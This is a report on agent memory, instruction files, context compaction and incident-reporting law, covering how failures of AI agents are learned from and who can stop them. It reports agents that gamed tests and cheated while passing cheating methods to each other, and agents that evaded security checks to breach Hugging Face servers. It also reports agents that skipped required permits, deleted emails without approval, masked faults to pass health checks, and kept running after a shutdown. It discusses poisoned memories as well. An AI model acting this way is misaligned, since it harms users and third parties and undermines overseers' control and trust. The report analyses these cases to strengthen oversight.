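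Lee and colleagues also counted new failures separately, because an average can hide them. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before, compared with 4.5% when it used WikiTrace. The older methods did about as badly as the rerun or worse.

The lag calculation assumed that each copy had a probability of p = 0.8 of learning from a failure, which now looks too high. On tasks the agent usually failed, WikiTrace raised the success rate by 35 percentage points compared with retrying, and the older methods raised it by 7 to 14 points. These gains are not estimates of p, because the lessons came from other tasks. But if p were 0.35, copies that learn alone would do better than the developer only if each failed more than once every 21 days, instead of once every 48.

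Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested two of the older methods on web-browsing tasks, with three full runs of each. Both methods had originally shown clear gains. One, ReasoningBank, had raised success on 684 tasks from the WebArena benchmark from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, which solved 54.8% of all 812 WebArena tasks without memory. Adding ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and the other method lowered it by 0.7 points.

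They then shuffled the tasks. In the usual order, easy tasks tend to come first, so an agent can collect reliable lessons before it meets difficult ones, but real users do not arrange their requests by difficulty. With the order shuffled, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points on average. The researchers also told the memory system whether each task had succeeded, an advantage that real agents often lack.

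The original study, *ReasoningBank* (2025), reported that learning from failures as well as successes raised the score on WebArena's shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7. This is the comparison closest to learning from an incident. However, Ye and colleagues found that the score of their agent without memory could vary by 3.7 points between runs on the same tasks. If the 2025 figures come from single runs, as was usual in such studies, the 3.2-point gain may be noise.

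Operating software is a more natural setting for lessons about failures, because the same service often breaks in the same way. In *The Long Game*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built an agent system that deploys, monitors and repairs applications. One agent proposes a repair and another tests whether the application is healthy again. If it is, the second agent writes a post-mortem describing the symptoms, cause and fix, and updates a summary that later agents read first. On a benchmark of operational faults, this memory cut the average time to resolve a fault by 38%.

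Before that test, however, Li and colleagues had filled the memory with post-mortems from an earlier run of the same benchmark. The result shows that the agents can recognise a fault they have already dealt with and reuse the repair. That is valuable if faults recur, but the 38% is little evidence of how the agents would handle new ones.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Many programmers write lessons for their agents by hand in a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), reports that more than 60,000 public code repositories had one by early 2026. The researchers tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 tasks from lesser-known repositories that already had such a file. Files written by the repositories' developers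 raised success by 2.4% on average, which was not statistically significant. Files generated by the agents lowered success slightly and raised costs by more than 20%.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with Claude Code and Codex, in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks per agent. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also looked at failures that had come close to passing and found that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one, the agent built a whole optimisation but introduced a bug that no note about the repository would have prevented.

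A file can still change how an agent works. One repository's file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it. The result comes from one agent in one repository, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

Both studies measured whether agents finish more tasks, but the files mostly describe a project and its conventions. Testing whether a written rule stops a particular mistake from recurring requires counting that mistake. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a software team that did this. When a human reviewer corrected an agent's code and the mistake seemed likely to recur, an engineer added a rule to a file that all the team's agents loaded. Over four weeks the file grew from five general rules to 18, plus more than 15 coding standards.

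The team tracked nine types of mistake through 11 working sessions. It counted 74 cases in which a session came after a rule against one of these mistakes, and the mistake did not recur in any of them. The team had no comparison group to show how often the agents would have made the mistakes without the rules, and the strength of the evidence depends on that rate. If each mistake would otherwise have appeared in one session out of ten, 74 clean results would almost never occur by chance, but at a rate of one in 50 they would occur about 22% of the time.

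This is still the closest example here to a lasting change that stops a failure from recurring, and the people using the agents achieved it without the developer's help. But the agents did not learn these lessons by themselves, because a reviewer noticed the mistake and an engineer decided it deserved a rule.

### Prohibitions that disappear from the context

A rule that prevents mistakes in a short session may not last through a long one. When an agent's context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and lets the agent continue from the summary. This is called compaction. The summary is meant to keep the task going, and it can do that even if it omits what the agent must not do.

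In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards the user told it to carry on, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 75 sessions, the summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the instruction survived. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

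*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. No model broke a rule while the original text was in its context. After the context was compacted into a summary, they broke one in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. Almost all of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation. Models seldom disclosed personal data or damaged a live database, even when the rule was missing from the summary, because their training already discourages this. The rules that a deployer adds for its own reasons, which the developer can't have trained into the model, are the most likely to disappear.

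Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, which showed that the fault lay mainly in the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's. Chen used very short summaries, which makes the loss worse. The violation rate was 7% with a limit of 300 words and 28% with a limit of 15.

Experiments with longer tasks and stronger models show that the loss accumulates. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a program to rebuild and three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that drops out does not come back. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while Claude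 Opus 4.6's omitted 0.5. The agents did cheat, but the missing rules don't explain it, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries of these sessions kept 81% of the users' instructions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests. One reason for the difference may be that Wang and colleagues inserted a rule into about 100,000 tokens of text, some of it stitched together from unrelated conversations, so the rule could easily look irrelevant. Each real session had a single purpose. The summaries of the real sessions dropped 6% of instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone.

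Chen found a simple remedy, as did Wang and colleagues. Both kept the rules separate from the summary and added them back after each compaction. In Chen's tests, this stopped the violations and used about 47 extra tokens. Wang and colleagues' version preserved over 90% of the rules, and agents complied with them in 93% to 96% of test questions.

### Written rules and enforced rules

A rule that stays in the context works only if the agent notices that it applies and gives it enough weight against the task. Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns, and Replit's agent acted against its owner's warnings even though they were in capital letters. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time and each decision is independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 decisions.

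Software can enforce some rules from outside the model. A mail server that rejects external addresses works just as well after compaction, because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. The agent may keep trying to email one, but it can't succeed unless it finds another route.

Christopher Meiklejohn, a programmer who builds a live-music app with Claude, spent several weeks testing whether a stricter process would make agents follow rules. In an earlier post, he had described a loop in which Claude saved a rule, ignored it, repeated the bug and saved the rule again. He then required every code change to come with a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that it worked. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* that agents skipped, broke or got around the permit nine times.

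Some of his repairs added text to the instruction file, which did not change what the next agent did. Another was a script to block any change without a permit, but it worked only if somebody installed it, and the agents' tasks gave them no reason to. Meiklejohn compares such measures to a height-limit sign at a car park, which a driver can ignore, whereas a steel bar at the same height stops a tall vehicle.

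Meiklejohn's gate had problems of its own. One version changed a file each time an agent submitted work, then rejected the work because a file had changed, so it blocked everything. A later version worked, but it let through a change that made every page of the app go blank. The change had the required permit and had passed the tests, but the tests had checked only the loading screen. The app went down during a concert, while people were using it to chat. Meiklejohn had to restore the old version by hand because an ordinary fix would have had to pass through the gate, which took about ten minutes.

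An enforced rule does what its author wrote, even when the author needed something else. Meiklejohn's most useful correction was probably the last one, an automatic test that fails whenever a page crashes. Unlike the permit, which checked for paperwork, the test checks for the harm itself, and no agent has to remember it.

This is one programmer's experience, and he was writing about failures, so his account leaves out the times agents obeyed the rules. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents generally follow their instruction files. The two accounts are compatible, because agents may readily follow an instruction that is part of the task, such as which tool to use, and neglect one that only adds a step. Agents can also break a rule nine times in a busy project even if they usually follow it.

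Many lessons can't be turned into rules that software enforces. Software can check an email address, but not whether an agent has understood what a customer wanted. Such lessons can only be kept as written rules.

### Passing a lesson to other people's agents

Meiklejohn's new test protects one app. Similarly, a lesson stored in an agent's memory helps only that agent unless somebody shares it, however quickly the agent learned it.

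Lessons kept in a text file are easy to share within a team. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents*, two agent products read the same file, so a rule learned while working with one immediately applied to the other. New employees' agents had all the earlier rules from the first day. Nine of the 15 lessons the team documented proved useful in a different repository, tool or type of task. Because the rules are plain text, the team could also keep them when it changed models, which it could not do with lessons stored in a model's weights.

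Sharing lessons between organisations is harder. Li and colleagues call the transfer of lessons between applications an open problem, even within one company. If two applications share a faulty library, a lesson from one can help the other, but faults that look alike may need different repairs. WikiTrace's small gain on new applications also suggests that lessons are hard to transfer. Organisations have business reasons not to share them either, since a detailed post-mortem describes the weaknesses of the system it came from.

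OpenAI's agents passed each other ways to cheat, which shows that agents can exchange lessons without better weights. A shared memory spreads whatever agents put into it, and in March's terms, every copy adopts the code at once. A wrong rule in one project's file harms that project, but in a memory shared by a thousand customers, it would be a fault in all their agents.

The easiest way for a local lesson to reach everyone is still through the developer, who can test it and build it into the next version, but the developer first has to hear about it. A team that solves its problem with a line in its own file has less reason to report it, so good local memory could delay the developer's fix. None of these experiments measured this effect.

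### Wrong, stale and planted lessons

Ye and colleagues traced how one bad lesson spread. Agents had to find distances and travel times on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, one agent used a formula for the straight-line distance between two points on a globe, which occasionally gave the right answer. The agent stored the method as a success and retrieved it more and more often in later tasks. Chance determined whether an agent discovered the formula, but agents that discovered it earlier relied on it more.

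Other lessons were sensible but useless because the agents could only browse web pages. For example, the agents advised themselves to use programming interfaces or to ask the user for confirmation. Ye and colleagues tried to improve the lessons by giving the memory system the grading criteria, the error messages and a clearer description of what the agents could do. Under one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% of an agent with no memory.

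A correct lesson can become wrong when circumstances change. Li and colleagues give the example of a post-mortem recording that a service crashes without a certain setting. If a redesign removes the need for that setting, an agent that trusts the post-mortem may waste time on the setting or restore it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when facts had reversed, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, while deleting the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. The rules framework above rarely removes a rule. That may have been harmless over four weeks but could become a problem over several years.

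Attackers can also plant lessons. Chen notes that the software that manages an agent's memory is open to poisoning, and a planted note can keep influencing the agent long after the attacker has left. Summaries may make this worse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model sometimes kept a claim but lost its source's limits on how it could be used. The agent then could not tell that the claim deserved less trust. Labelling each stored entry with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

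Memory also makes an agent less like the one the developer tested. Ye and colleagues gave identical agents the same tasks in the same order, and the agents with memory usually varied more from run to run than those without. On one set of 48 tasks, memory widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 2 points to 10. A chance difference early in a run changes the agent's first notes, which change its later work and notes. March's model suggests that this variety could help a fleet of agents discover something new, but a developer can't test every memory its customers' agents will accumulate.

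The drift can affect safety as well as skill. Lee and colleagues cite work in which agents behaved less safely when they reused experience from harmless tasks. Li and colleagues found that their agents sometimes repaired faults in unacceptable ways, such as raising the memory limit for a program that was leaking memory. The application then passes its health check, so the agent could record the repair as a success and reuse it. A human reviewer would be more likely to notice the problem if they read the post-mortem.

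### Changing the weights during use

All the agents in these experiments kept their lessons outside the weights. Updating the weights after each task would avoid some of the problems, because a lesson in the weights takes up no context and can't drop out of a summary. Updating them might also improve skill, which is what Khatri found the coding agents lacked.

The main obstacle is that learning something new can damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A toy model is enough to show how. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output for the inputs x₁ and x₂ is

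w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With both weights at 0.5, the model correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 0. If we train it on this example alone, only w₁ changes, because the second input is zero. Training stops when w₁ reaches 0, and the model now gives 0.5 for (1, 1) instead of 1. Training on both examples would have found the weights 0 and 1, which give the right output for both.

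In a large model the same thing happens across billions of weights. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the error on the old and new tasks, that is, the directions in which the weights would have to move for each error to grow fastest. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the error on the old task by about

−η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the error on old examples grows. Training on old examples together with new ones limits the damage. A developer has the old examples, but a deployer who wants an agent to learn from yesterday's failure usually doesn't. The knowledge at risk includes the model's safety training, so a harmless lesson about a database could in principle weaken an unrelated refusal.

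Researchers are trying to make the updates more selective. Ye and colleagues mention sparse memory fine-tuning, which adds trainable memory slots to the model and mainly changes those that are more active on the new task than on ordinary text. In the toy model's terms, the aim is to avoid changing the weights that other knowledge depends on. Ye and colleagues also mention Titans and Hope, two model designs with built-in memory mechanisms.

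These remain research methods, and separate weights for every customer would be hard to operate. A developer can now serve many customers from one set of weights and test it once. If each customer's agent changed its own weights, the developer would have to store and test every version and could no longer correct them all by replacing one file. Cursor retrains its model every few hours, which comes fairly close to learning at the point of use, but it trains one model centrally and tests each version before release. In the near future, agents that learn this way will probably do so through text.

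### Who controls the memory

An advantage of storing lessons as text is that people can read and correct them. In Li and colleagues' system, the agents write the memory themselves, and human operators can read it and add corrections. In the rules framework, people decide which rules to include. Each rule includes the event that led to it, and any change must go through the same review as a code change. One rule required agents always to close a certain type of object after use, while another prohibited them from closing one variety of it. The team checked which was right and narrowed the first rule.

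The second arrangement is slower, but it catches some of the errors that the first lets through. Ye and colleagues call unvalidated lessons "merely unverified hypotheses" and want people to be able to find and correct them early. Gloaguen and colleagues' results support this a little, since files from the repositories' developers did significantly better than agent-generated ones.

The harness determines what happens to an agent's lessons, no matter who writes them. It sets when compaction happens, which model writes the summary and what the summary must include. Salle and colleagues' prompt explicitly asked for the user's constraints, but the summaries still lost many of them. Chen tested three models with the same rules placed in different parts of the context. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rules were in the system prompt, which the harness left intact. It raised the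 violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rules were given as user instructions, and by 45 points when they were entries in the agent's memory.

The developer or the deployer controls the system prompt, so their rules lasted in Chen's test, while the lessons of the user and the agent disappeared. A deployer that builds its own harness can add the users' rules back after each summary. Someone who uses a finished product can usually only repeat the instruction, and first has to notice that the agent has lost it.

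## Who is able to change, restrict or stop the system

When an agent loses an instruction, its user can repeat the instruction or close the program. The user's employer can restrict the agent by removing its access to email, which protects people while the fault remains. The developer can change how the agent stores instructions for every user, and only this change repairs the fault.

The table compares the powers of five groups. The times are rough and come mostly from the cases in earlier sections. The seven days for a regulator is the EU AI Act's time limit for acting on a report about a high-risk system.

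| Who | What they see of a failure | What they can change | What they can stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own transcripts and usage data, and whatever others report | Weights, training, default prompts, product software | The system for everyone it serves, but not downloaded copies of open weights | Hours or days for a prompt or setting, often months for weights |
| Deployer | Its own logs, complaints and losses, but not the training | Its own prompts, permissions, tools and procedures | Its own use | Minutes or hours, if somebody has the authority |
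| User | The result, if the fault is visible | Instructions, stored notes, some settings | Usually the task in hand | At once, after noticing |
| Affected third party | The harm, often without knowing which system caused it | Its own defences | Nothing in the system itself | Hours to block access, months or years through a court |
| Regulator | What companies, complainants and the press report | Rules and conditions of sale or use | A product or service, where the law allows | Seven days after a report in the EU, often months elsewhere |

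Third parties have the least power to stop a system, and sometimes very little time to act. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face could defend its servers, but it could not stop the evaluation the agents came from.

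Many deployers are also further removed from the model's developer than the table suggests. A hospital may buy a scheduling agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. If the fault is in the model's weights, both the hospital and the software firm have to wait for the model's developer to fix it.

### Why a deployer may leave a faulty agent running

Most deployers can switch an agent off, but whether they do depends on who bears the cost of the harm it causes. Suppose an agent saves a company $2,000 a day, and a fault in it causes $5,000 of harm a day, $1,000 to the company and $4,000 to other people. Stopping the agent would cost the company $2,000 a day and save it $1,000, so the company has a financial reason to keep it running. Stopping it would save the company and the other people a net $3,000 a day between them.

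Stopping an agent is even more disruptive if nobody at the company can do the work without it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends that workplaces rehearse periods in which an AI tool is unavailable or gives poor results. It also suggests that less experienced staff do some tasks unaided, to show whether they are losing the skill. A single rehearsal probably isn't enough. One meta-analysis cited in the paper found that workplace resilience training had a small effect soon afterwards (0.26 standard deviations) and almost none at follow-up (0.07). It measured how well people cope in general, not how well they shut down software, but both skills tend to fade without practice.

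Liu and colleagues point out that being able to detect a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system. They recommend the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, which includes override, incident response and recovery but is voluntary.

### What one audit found

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) drew up 16 indicators of whether a company that supplies AI agents helps others withstand those agents' failures. They tried the indicators on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and sorting 142 relevant passages by hand.

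Logging was one of the strong points. Microsoft describes audit records that show what an agent decided, which data it used, how confident it was and whether a person reviewed the decision. The researchers found no commitment to an emergency shutdown, although Microsoft sells a tool that checks an agent's actions as it runs and can block risky ones. A customer can therefore stop an action in its own business, but Microsoft has made no public promise about what happens if the same agent fails for all customers.

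Disclosure of incidents was limited. Microsoft reported that none of its 2024 incidents resulted from an AI malfunction or from harmless use, and Simons and colleagues ask what the company counted as an incident. Microsoft generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not compensating people harmed by an agent.

Microsoft's code of conduct requires business customers to provide human oversight and control access. Simons and colleagues see this kind of guidance as passing responsibility to customers. That is partly reasonable, since a customer knows its own workplace better than Microsoft does. But a customer can't watch for a fault it has never heard of, which makes the limited disclosure more serious.

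The audit covers only what Microsoft has published, so a commitment missing from the audit may still exist in a private contract. The researchers chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount, so a similar search would probably turn up less at a typical company. They haven't tested whether other people would sort the passages in the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. They would also need to survey Microsoft's customers to find out how many keep the logs, have ever practised a shutdown or tell one another about failures.

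### How a lesson travels up to the developer

Reports of a failure usually start with a user's complaint. Suppose that users tell their employer about one failure in ten, that the employer passes on one complaint in five, and that the developer recognises half of those as a fault in its system. The developer then learns of only one failure in a hundred, even if no one is especially careless. At that rate, local learning was better than central repair in the lag calculation.

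Complaints can also reach the right people and have no effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they repeatedly discounted the incidents. OpenAI's on-call staff received a correct alert in June but let the evaluation continue.

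Public incident databases let people learn about failures without relying on the deployer or the developer. But the databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they mostly contain failures that were already public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to monitor such databases, the press and research papers. They also agree to give users, third parties and companies that build on their models a clear channel for reporting incidents.

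A legal notice is slower but harder to ignore. The Next Web reported that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Such notices can force a company to hand over evidence, but they don't guarantee that an engineer sees it, as Waymo's promptly paid tickets suggest.

### What the law makes companies report

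Of the three main laws, only the EU's AI Act requires deployers to report problems and to stop using a system. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and essential services. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that a system is a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider (the Act's word for the developer) and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities.

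The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

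During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This need not delay a repair for long. A developer can keep a copy of the faulty version, as Anthropic did, so that it could replay its incidents after releasing newer models.

Deployers don't have these duties yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The obligations for other high-risk systems start in 2028. It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 applies yet. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, so on paper the duty has applied since 2 August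 2026. But it does postpone the sections that define a high-risk system, so the duty seems to have nothing to apply to until those sections take effect.

Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. For an agent that its developer updates every few weeks, whether the rules apply may depend on which changes count as significant. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

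A separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories of the code of practice promise a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

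California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their reporting duties on developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. The two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

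| Law | Applies from | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, in practice | Provider, after hearing from the deployer or finding out itself | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Model developer | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
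| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developer | Catastrophic harm, or loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Reasonable belief that a similar incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the California triggers, and Mayer Brown (2025) gives the deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* gives New York's 72-hour rule and its "reasonable belief" test, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date. New York's 24-hour rule comes from a weaker source, the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

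Under the same article, a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. California's law has a similar requirement.

The Hugging Face attack might not have met any of the American tests. It injured nobody and, as far as is known, did far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents evaded automated security checks, but this happened during an evaluation, which the deception clause may exclude. The school-bus violations, the deleted Replit database and the Claude Code faults would have fallen far short of the tests. These laws are meant for catastrophes, so they can't be expected to collect reports of the smaller failures from which a developer might learn to prevent one.

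California's reports also have a limited audience. The state's emergency office publishes an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. State officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Deployers are not on the list. If incidents occur evenly through the year, they take at least six months on average to appear in the summary, and a deployer may not recognise its own system there.

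New York's law widens access to incident reports, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that it doesn't regulate deployers as a class either. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version, she noted that a developer reporting on a model another company had modified could describe the limits of its knowledge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her note. This allowance is sensible, but the company that modified the model has no matching duty to report, even though it probably knows what went wrong.

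### Models that never leave the laboratory

According to The Next Web, the EU's incident-reporting duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never placed on the market. If so, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what that model did, even though the victim was an outside company.

The gap may be narrower than this. A model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory that gives its staff a powerful unreleased model as a daily coding assistant might therefore fall under the Act. OpenAI's agents, however, were in training and evaluation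 runs, which may not count as putting a system into service.

California comes closer to closing the gap. Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says incident reports must also state whether internal use was involved. But the threshold for an incident is as high for internal use as for external use, so a developer would not have to report an agent that broke the rules by reaching the internet but hurt nobody.

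### How aviation and car recalls differ

Aviation authorities can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates a type of aircraft to inspect it, repair it or limit how it flies. An airline can thus learn from a competitor's accident on another continent. Car recalls also produce public findings, so any robotaxi company can read Waymo's recall report and check whether its own cars might wrongly treat stopping for a school bus as blocking it. SB 53 would not give a company that uses an AI agent a comparable account of someone else's failure.

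Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing justified a new subsystem on the 737 MAX by pointing to its good performance in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, and pilots were not told about key differences. A series of fatal accidents followed. Pilots needed the information before the first accident, when no incident report could have supplied it. The authorities did have the power to ground the whole fleet, and they kept it grounded for well over a year while Boeing worked on a repair.

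AI systems also change faster than aircraft. For a talk planned for QCon San Francisco in November 2026, the engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda warns that models, prompts and permissions may all have changed by the time a team acts on what it learned from an incident. A directive about one version of an agent could be out of date within weeks. Findings would have to describe how the failure happened, for example that a summary left out prohibitions, so that deployers could test their own versions for it.

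*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for lessons about an American reporting system. It leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system. This keeps the study manageable, but deployers often can't tell at first whether an agent acted on a bad lesson it had learned itself or one that an attacker had planted, so they would need one place to report both.

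### Central repair or local control

The case for leaving repair to the developer is strong. The developer can test a fix once and send it to everyone, but if every deployer made its own repairs, there would be thousands of variants that the developer had never tested. Kroll and colleagues give another reason to be wary of local responsibility. They argue that much current AI safety work leaves operators and users to control risk, and that they then take the blame for faults somebody else designed.

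Critics of this arrangement worry about dependence. Liu and colleagues describe a team that looks well coordinated but is fragile, because every difficult case ends up with the same specialist. A developer is in that position for all its customers, and has to weigh a hazard at one warehouse against faults that affect millions of people. Simons and colleagues cite researchers who argue that decentralised systems adapt better, because people close to a failure have better information and can respond sooner.

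Defenders of central repair can reply that the warehouse is free to restrict its agent while it waits for a repair. As the lag calculation showed, a prompt restriction can prevent more failures than a much faster repair. Critics answer that a restriction only works if the warehouse knows about the hazard, can manage without the agent and has a reason to care about the people at risk. The research that Simons and colleagues cite supports part of this answer, since it also includes a warning that decentralised markets produce too many harmful goods.

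Supporters of central control mostly argue about how to repair a system, while supporters of local control mostly argue about how to restrict it, so they disagree less than they seem to. A fault in the weights needs a central repair, whatever one thinks of the developer. It is harder to agree on who should decide whether to restrict a system when the company running it would lose money and the people at risk are not its customers.

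### Proposals for sharing the power to act

A deployer's right to stop an agent would be more useful if the contract let the deployer suspend a faulty agent without paying for it, return to an earlier version and receive prompt notice of failures elsewhere. Permission to switch the agent off would add little by itself. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that the AI Act already provides for voluntary model terms, but for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Similar terms for deployers would help small firms that can't negotiate with a large developer.

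Such a right does not help people outside the contract. In Austin, Waymo was the deployer, and it refused the school district's request for a pause. Affected people would need someone independent who could order a temporary restriction, limited to particular places and hours, before the cause of the failure is known. The EU's seven-day rule comes closest, but it applies only after someone reports a serious incident, and a series of near misses might never qualify. The power would also need a safeguard against rivals and nuisance complaints, perhaps by making each restriction expire unless the evidence supported renewing it.

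The evidence for sharing findings is better, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing full traces could be dangerous because they may contain stored secrets or customers' private data. OpenAI's agents read 956 such secrets inside the company, according to The Next Web. A short account of how the failure happened, sent within days to everyone who uses the system, would keep most of the benefit, and independent investigators could see the full traces.

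Simons and colleagues suggest that policymakers could eventually require the measures that their indicators show to be missing. The indicators are easy to apply because they rely on public documents, but this also means a company could improve its profile just by publishing better documents. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of risk management, which people perform as an end in itself. Liu and colleagues propose metrics that are harder to fake, including near misses, cases in which staff overrode the AI, and recovery time.

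A timed shutdown drill would be a good addition. Someone gives the order without warning, and the company records how long the last copy takes to stop. At OpenAI, a drill in the spring might have exposed the weakness that left one version of the model running after the July shutdown.
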